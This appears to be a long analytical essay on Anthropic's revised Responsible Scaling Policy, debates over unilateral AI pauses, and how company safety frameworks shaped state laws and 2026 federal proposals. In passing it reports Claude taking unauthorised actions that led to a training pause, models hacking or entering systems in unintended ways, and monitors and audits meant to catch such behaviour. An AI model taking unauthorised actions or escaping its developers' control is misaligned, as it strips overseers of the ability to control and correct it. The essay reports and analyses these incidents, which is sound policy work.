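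Anthropic's staff often made stronger claims about the RSP than its text supported. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that it very much did. Habryka, who had many such conversations, recalls that he and Hubinger set up a prediction market on the subject and that its terms made no exception for a change of policy.

When Habryka brought up this exchange in 2026, Hubinger replied that he had only been describing what the RSP said, and that his hopes for RSPs had always depended on regulation. Habryka then compared him to a website owner who assures a user that the site never shares private messages with third parties, then rewrites the privacy policy a week later and shares them. Hubinger is right about the text, but someone who asks whether a company will actually stop wants to know how it will behave, and the most important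 part of the answer is that the company can rewrite the rule. Some Anthropic employees presented the company's published plan as a promise. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily take the policy for a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

### What replaced it

In version 3.0 of the RSP, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry recommendations still match capabilities with safeguards, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Karnofsky compares the recommendations to the American system for approving drugs, because a developer would have to make a good case that its risks were low but could choose how to make it. He would want governments to enforce them if the political will existed.

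The company now sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, as goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and says it will grade its progress openly. One goal is to attack its own systems with largely automated methods that find more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep a central record of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search it for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI models.

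Anthropic doesn't have to stop training if it misses a goal, but Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews to give people a strong reason to meet it. He also thinks realistic goals get better results, just as a runner does better aiming for a personal best than for a world record. People at Anthropic have debated whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments, and he calls this an open question.

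Anthropic also promised regular risk reports, but it committed to outside review only after its models became far more capable. One reason, according to Karnofsky, is that a reviewer would see secrets and could criticise the company in public, and the company could hardly answer without revealing those secrets. He adds that independent reviewers are scarce, because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work. He admits that the threshold for review should ideally be lower, and that his team chose to spend its time on other things.

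The most important change is that Anthropic no longer stops by default when its safeguards are late. Under the 2023 policy, it had to stop unless it changed the policy or an exception applied. Now it stops only if no competitor is close, or if every competitor with a similar model can make a strong safety argument. An escape clause that METR had proposed became the ordinary rule. Karnofsky sees the two remaining conditions for stopping mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. He argues that the company knows too little about its competitors' models and safeguards to promise more.

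### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. These goals don't require an unbreakable promise, as long as a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it has publicly linked to safety.

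His earlier writing mostly supports him. In October 2023 he hoped that broad support for conditional pausing would make good regulation easier to get. In 2024 he warned that patchy enforcement could hold back responsible developers while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. But his 2024 definition of an if-then commitment includes a plain statement that the developer will delay if necessary, and he introduced the escape clause separately, as something a company could add. Readers therefore had some reason to think that the standard version meant a company would stop on its own.

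He became less confident that anyone can write such rules in advance. He had assumed that companies would refuse to promise what they could not do, and that some targets that looked impossible might prove achievable. He also admits that he already thought one target, protecting model weights from states, was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He still thought it worth agreeing that such protection was desirable, and expected people to "figure something out" if time ran short and no regulation came. So he helped design a rule that he expected companies to revise in the circumstances that later arose. That may have been reasonable, but people relying on the rule would have wanted to know that he expected this.

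Karnofsky now thinks that rigid promises often add too little safety to justify their drawbacks. If employees find a requirement unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, or turn against safety work in general. The people who care most about safety also do much of the compliance work, which can take them away from more useful work. When Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4, he saw none of the urgency of the previous round. The staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

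Karnofsky's best example of success complicates this argument. Anthropic built its defences against jailbreaks under the old policy, when missing the standard could have delayed a release. He believes that most of the pressure came from everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared the goal. He may be right, but one company's experience is not enough to separate the effect of the public goal from the effect of a possible delay.

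Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 partly supports him. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote there that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

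The decision was close. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. If Anthropic had faced a compulsory halt, it would have had a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

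But a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the law may explain the admission better than the new RSP does. The consequences are also much milder than they would have been. Anthropic plans more internal monitoring, security research and alignment testing at this threshold. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

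### The critics' case

Habryka believes that Anthropic broke a meaningful promise, and says that its defenders often dismissed or insulted people who predicted that it would. In his view, the company has set misleading expectations so many times that outsiders can hardly deal with it except as adversaries. He has no complaint about Karnofsky's own statements, which he found clear and consistent over the years.

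Another critic wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky replied that other big projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change. He was also surprised that he had seen so few specifics about who had promised what. Habryka's account of his exchange with Hubinger gives one example, though Hubinger disputes what it shows.

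Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used an escape clause when it had to. Karnofsky does not think this would obviously have been wrong. But the staff would have had two incompatible sets of priorities until then, and he doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone while the evidence remained ambiguous. Other companies might instead have learned that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. He also did not believe in February 2026 that the risk from current models was high, so Anthropic could not honestly have made the admission that METR's clause required.

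The timing still looks suspicious, because the new policy dropped the entry-level researcher threshold just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. In Karnofsky's defence, he had been pushing for a revision since February 2025, and he feared that a change at the last moment would look much worse.

Some critics also object that he treats the political climate as something Anthropic has no part in shaping. One of them wrote that Amodei had helped create that climate and should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Nine months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he did want it to slow down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

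The value of that assurance depends on how much one trusts the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that even the standards it holds up to others are woefully inadequate. For someone with this view, a policy that relies on Anthropic's judgement offers little protection, and a stricter policy that Anthropic can rewrite offers only a little more.

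### Whether competitors would follow

Karnofsky's remaining reasons concern other companies. He strongly doubts that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would rather stop together than race. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's halt as an opportunity. A more hopeful possibility is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to stop as long as the others do.

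This table gives an illustrative ranking of four outcomes from a rival's point of view, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| Outcome | Rival in an assurance game | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Rival that does not want a joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies stop | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival continues | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the rival stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |

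If Anthropic halts, a rival in an assurance game stops too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival continues, but it would accept an enforceable agreement to stop together because it prefers a joint halt to both companies continuing. A rival that does not want a joint halt would continue and refuse the agreement, so only a government could stop it.

In all three cases, Anthropic's halt benefits a rival that keeps racing. Competitors could therefore welcome a halt, as Karnofsky expects, and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The test is whether they would accept a deal. Altman's and Musk's calls for a slowdown suggest that some might, though making those calls required little of them. Zuckerberg's opposition suggests that others would not.

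Companies also face this choice repeatedly. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma might respect a joint halt if it expects the other side to respond to cheating by racing in every later round. If we treat the rankings as amounts and let δ be the probability that the race lasts for another round, respecting the halt is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Respecting the halt is therefore at least as good as cheating only if δ is at least 1/2. A company that thinks the next model could decide the race will estimate a much lower δ. On this reasoning, voluntary agreements become harder to sustain as AI becomes more dangerous.

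Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that opponents of unilateral pauses often attack too rigid a version. In the version he prefers, a company stops frontier training and moves its staff to alignment and product work, then resumes if the pause does not lead others to pause.

A time limit makes a halt worthwhile at a much lower probability that the rival will follow. Let *p* be that probability, and suppose that Anthropic has the preferences of a company in an assurance game. If it keeps racing, it gets 2. If it halts for good, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, so halting is better only if *p* is above one third. If it instead halts briefly, and a failed attempt loses it only a tenth as much, leaving it with 1.9, the attempt is worthwhile if *p* is above about 5%. If four rivals all had to follow, and each had an independent 50% chance of doing so,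 *p* would be about 6%, which is just enough to justify a short halt but far too low for a permanent one.

This calculation leaves out the risk that a false alarm would make the next warning less credible, which Karnofsky emphasises. He also argues that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that stops and falls behind may weaken its own case for regulation. He thinks a unilateral pause could someday be right, but that nobody can yet describe the circumstances well enough to commit to one.

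Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a halt that depends on what others do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which companies tend not to do. The two rules on delay that remain in Anthropic's RSP have this weakness.

Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against a strategy called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander gives his first choice as a mutual pause that includes governments and his second as a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of those companies building powerful AI as early as they can and using their lead to make it safer.

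Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is the same as an openly domineering race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason.

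A comment under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts numbers on one such reason. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%, and leaving the race would forfeit that gain. But if its participation also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance by seven percentage points, the benefit is gone. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

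### Delays that no threshold required

Anthropic held back several times in 2026 although its RSP did not require it to. In April it said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

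The company kept a dangerous model from the public until it had safeguards, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve. But the RSP's rules on delay depend on how much AI can contribute to AI research, so hacking ability does not trigger them.

By the start of September, Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and that trigger an automatic pause if the staff cannot resolve the alert in time, Fortune (2026) reported. This is a small-scale if-then commitment,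 and in one respect it is more binding than any RSP, because the pause takes effect without anyone having to decide on it.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's essay, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) all describe a delay in training. So does the text of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), although its headline mentions release. Constantin reports that Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve.

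In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No safety incident had prompted the decision. The reasoning has the form of an if-then commitment, since the company may train the next generation only if it first reaches a higher standard. But Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, which leaves outsiders little to check.

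One reader wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, which would be a large sacrifice to make for a fake delay.

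Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. The rise suggests that a company can announce a short delay for safety reasons without frightening its shareholders. However, one morning's prices are weak evidence, and the six-week delay is far shorter than the halt of possibly years that Karnofsky feared.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The period could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Unlike the RSP's rules on delay, the waiting period has a simple trigger and applies whatever competitors do, although Amodei calls it an experiment.

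The waits would probably cause little delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models remain before a point of no return, so 14-day waits would add up to 84 days even if all progress stopped during them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a detailed model of how AI might speed up its own development. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the minimum Amodei wants the law to require, by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

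In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. The November delay is consistent with that, because the RSP did not require it. It also supports his view that a company can act carefully without a binding rule. But Anthropic chose the delay's timing, length and standard, and if its leaders had rejected another delay because a competitor was too close, outsiders might never have heard of it.

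A promise also helps others before a halt is needed, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down can plan around a halt that Anthropic has promised, but not around one that depends on its leaders' judgment at the time. And a voluntary delay of six weeks is weak evidence of what a company would do if it needed years, as it might to protect its weights from the most capable states.

A more limited promise might avoid both problems. Anthropic has shown that it can wait six weeks, so it could commit to halting for that long whenever it meets a published threshold, and to resuming afterwards if no other company follows. That would avoid the open-ended halt that Karnofsky objects to, though someone would still have to choose the thresholds. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, and Habryka has asked him to publish it.

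## How far company commitments became law

One of Karnofsky's main arguments for voluntary commitments was that governments could later turn them into rules for everyone. His September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment sketched how this might happen. Over the next one to two years, more companies would publish if-then commitments, and governments and civil society groups might do so too. Companies that already had commitments would carry them out, learn what was practical and improve them. After one to two years, attention would begin to shift to outside audits and formal standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. Once the practices were mature enough for such standards, perhaps after about two years, policymakers could base regulations on the commitments that had worked.

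He called this an example timeline, so it is closer to a scenario than a prediction. But it gives an order and rough dates, which can be compared with the texts that governments and companies have since adopted.

### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The first step began before Karnofsky wrote, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies included the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

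In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

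That is an if-then commitment, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors press ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models. It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it faces no penalty for breaking the commitment.

Anthropic signed the commitments, but its current policy requires a delay in only two situations, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model at all. Anthropic could reply that the text allowed companies' approaches to evolve and that it published its reasons for the change. If that reply is sound, the promise to halt bound each company only as long as the company still agreed with it.

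### The European code

The European Union (EU) tied a similar promise to a binding law, the AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk. It must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and it may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges that the risk meets them. It must also protect unreleased model weights with the security measures the code lists or equivalent ones. Finally, it must have independent evaluators test the model, unless it searches and finds nobody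 qualified, or the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe.

As under the Seoul commitments, the company decides whether it has to stop. But here a regulator sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it, and under the EU AI Act the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Three state laws from one template

California passed the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took its final form on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the law mainly requires large developers to "write, implement, and comply with" a framework for their frontier models and publish it, and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a new model.

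The duty to comply turns a company's own promise into a legal obligation. If a framework includes a rule to halt, the state can in principle punish the company for ignoring it. But the company writes the framework, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. The law therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep strict promises out.

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite that matched California's law almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators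 then negotiated some additions.

The text she signed in December 2025 still contained the ban (Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*). The agreed amendments followed on 27 March 2026 and replaced the ban with California's approach (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish a framework and comply with it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

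New York went beyond California in two ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, enforces the law (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). The office can also issue rules, so New York could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

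Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It was the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states used "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their laws are therefore closer to one state adopting the idea of a company framework and two copying it than to three states adopting it independently.

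The template is easiest to see in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version that predates the final Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

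The framework must then describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, reviewing those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and securing unreleased weights. Most of these subjects already appeared in the companies' own policies. But the developer only has to describe its approach. The bill does not specify any tripwires or require a particular safeguard for any capability. A developer that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

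From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. Much like the outside review that Anthropic voluntarily commissions each year, the audit checks compliance, so a company could pass by fully following a poor framework.

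Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company that barely counts as large, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. The bill bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois only if they have not filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

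The table compares the five texts.

| Instrument | Published framework | Specific safeguards | Outside audit | Halt if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024), voluntary | Yes | No, only general good practice | No | Yes, at thresholds the company sets |
| EU code (2025), a voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Summary only, where needed | Partly, for the security of weights | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
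| California SB 53 (2025), binding | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026), binding | Yes | No | No | No, though the first version barred some releases |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026), binding | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |

Only the two texts that companies can decline to sign include a halt. The state laws may also not last. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine noted when New York amended its law.

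### How the forecast did

Companies took the first step. Governments did much less, although Karnofsky had hoped they would publish their own tripwires as a check on the companies' choices. The European code lists risks that every signatory must assess, but it too leaves the thresholds to the companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took the second step. They ran the tests, put safeguards in place and revised their policies based on what they learned. Karnofsky had expected this learning to produce better ways of keeping the commitments. At Anthropic, it also persuaded the leaders that one of the commitments was a mistake.

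Standards and audits are behind schedule. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's published plan for regulation. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that most of what the plan needed to work did not exist yet, including agreed definitions of thresholds and institutions able to assess models. Audits have moved faster than standards. Illinois passed its audit requirement within the two years Karnofsky forecast, and The Straits Times reported that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to independent assessment by METR. But Illinois does not require any developer to be audited until 2028, more than three years after the forecast.

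California passed its law one year after the Carnegie paper, before there were mature standards to build on, even though regulation was supposed to come last. This was possible because the law depends very little on the science of testing. A company can publish a framework and follow it even if no one knows how to measure the risk. A law requiring specific safeguards at specific capability levels would have needed the tests and standards that were missing.

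In the same paper, Karnofsky wrote that developers should ultimately be "regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves", but the state laws mainly hold developers to rules they write themselves.

### Karnofsky's verdict

In February 2026, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that having "an RSP-ish policy" was a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. But he did not think anyone had come close to regulation that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances.

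The first half of this verdict is plainly right, but the second half is a little too strong. When he wrote, Hochul had already signed a bill that barred the release of unreasonably risky models, although everyone involved knew that she would soon replace it. California's legislature had also passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. In both states, the legislature passed stricter rules than the governor would accept. Lawmakers were therefore more willing to accept a conditional halt than the final laws suggest, though New York's version let developers judge the risk of their own models.

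Karnofsky explained the result by saying that, in his experience, policymakers want to know which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require something developers already do. In 2023 he had hoped that company policies would serve as a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available option if it was weak. He now puts more emphasis on getting companies to adopt useful measures that don't slow them down, so that the law can later require these of everyone.

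Basing law on what companies already do can improve monitoring, testing and reporting, but it is badly suited to producing a pause. Some company would have to pause first, and a pause is meant to slow a company down. The short delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are the first examples a legislator could cite.

He also considered how regulators might interpret Anthropic's decision to stop promising a halt. They might conclude that the companies' safety standards were empty talk, since no company planned to meet them alone, or that the companies could not keep the risk low without regulation and transparency rules were not enough. He thought both conclusions were mostly true and that regulators might as well know it. He thereby conceded that the revision might have made ambitious regulation less likely.

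### The turn towards governing the pace

During 2026 the American debate moved beyond what companies should publish. In early May, the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead in AI. He later signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation.

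In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory rules, including government power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), developers would have to test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder reported that they would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, with a system for rating and assigning evaluators to keep developers from choosing a lenient one.

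This is an if-then commitment in which the government controls what happens once the condition is met. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the main difference was that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

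The statement is a request for the means to slow down, so that governments and companies have the option if they need it. It is not a conditional commitment, because it contains no condition and its signatories promised nothing. Their reasoning is close to Karnofsky's, since they wrote that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

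On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

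The accord contains no thresholds and no promise to delay, so it is not an if-then commitment either. Companies should fix the problems they find, but they can keep training while they do. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord does extend a promise of outside checks to Meta and xAI, whose leaders had very different views about slowing down. Perhaps they could all sign because the accord didn't require any company to slow down.

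### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The first three are ongoing duties that would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its tests showed.

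The conditional part gives the government the power to block releases, training and internal use if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and supports the power, but expects contested judgements because the science of assessing risk is weak. A government would thus face the same grey zone that troubled Anthropic, and it would again matter a great deal who bears the burden of proof.

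Another of Amodei's formulations would put more of the burden on developers. It would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is very close to Karnofsky's original idea, except that a regulator would decide when to stop instead of the company. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. That limit would apply whether or not a test detects danger.

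The speed limit is a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days for any model with significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Although a new model triggers the wait, this is not an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense, because the wait doesn't depend on the developer finding a dangerous capability and ends on a fixed date whether or not any safeguard is ready. That makes it easy to enforce and hard to dispute, but it gives no assurance that the model is safe when the wait ends.

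The developer could still sell the model in the meantime. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 60-day wait would keep its newest model out of research about half the time, and a 90-day wait about three quarters of the time. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The estimate by Gould and Bostock uses the same group's model of AI progress, so it is not independent confirmation.

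The Straits Times took the gap between this proposal and Anthropic's own 14 days as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company. The gap also roughly fits Karnofsky's argument, since a company should be willing to accept a longer delay if its competitors must accept it too.

Lifland's main objection is that even the full programme is too small. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one meanwhile.

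Amodei also wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz, often a critic of his, strongly agrees on both points. If states could not go further, a weak federal law could cancel the audits in Illinois.

### What moved governments

Responsible scaling policies probably shaped much of the content of the state laws. The idea of a published framework built on capability thresholds was new in 2023, and California made it law two years later. New York and Illinois quickly copied the text, which also supports Karnofsky's view that it helps to have a workable model ready.

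SB 53 may also resemble the companies' policies because the companies helped shape it. Route Fifty reports that the bill became law after significant changes at the urging of powerful AI developers. Their influence could explain the resemblance even if no legislator thought well of RSPs. There is a separate dispute over whether the policies also held back stricter laws.

The policies had much less influence on the events of 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, but the federal government did not respond with new safety rules. That year Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI without passing a federal law in place of state rules. The White House began to consider testing only after Anthropic had shown in April 2026 how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. In a statement published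 in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute called Mythos "a wakeup call" and took the White House's interest as recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and has little reason to credit voluntary ones, but the order of events supports its view.

Incidents also influenced the accord. Under it, companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects this wording to the cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Basu describes the whole accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei begins his explanation for changing his mind by describing how drastically AI progress had sped up since about the summer. The employees were also worried about automated research.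 None of them argued that a model had crossed a line in a company's policy and that the policy now required a slowdown.

The influence of campaigns is harder to judge. Pause campaigners had asked for something like a pacing mechanism since 2023 with little success, and the employees' statement attracted senior signatories only once the companies believed they were close to automating their own research. The campaigners may have prepared some of those signatories to see the danger, but the evidence does not show how many.

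The policies did give people experience and wording to use once demand for action rose. METR, where the RSP framework began, now supplies evaluators who work inside Anthropic. The regular risk reports in Anthropic's June proposal resemble those its own policy had required since February. Without RSPs, officials in 2026 would probably have had fewer experienced evaluators and less wording that had already been tested, but they would have faced the same hacking incidents and rapid progress.

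## What Open Philanthropy funded, and how far this view explains it

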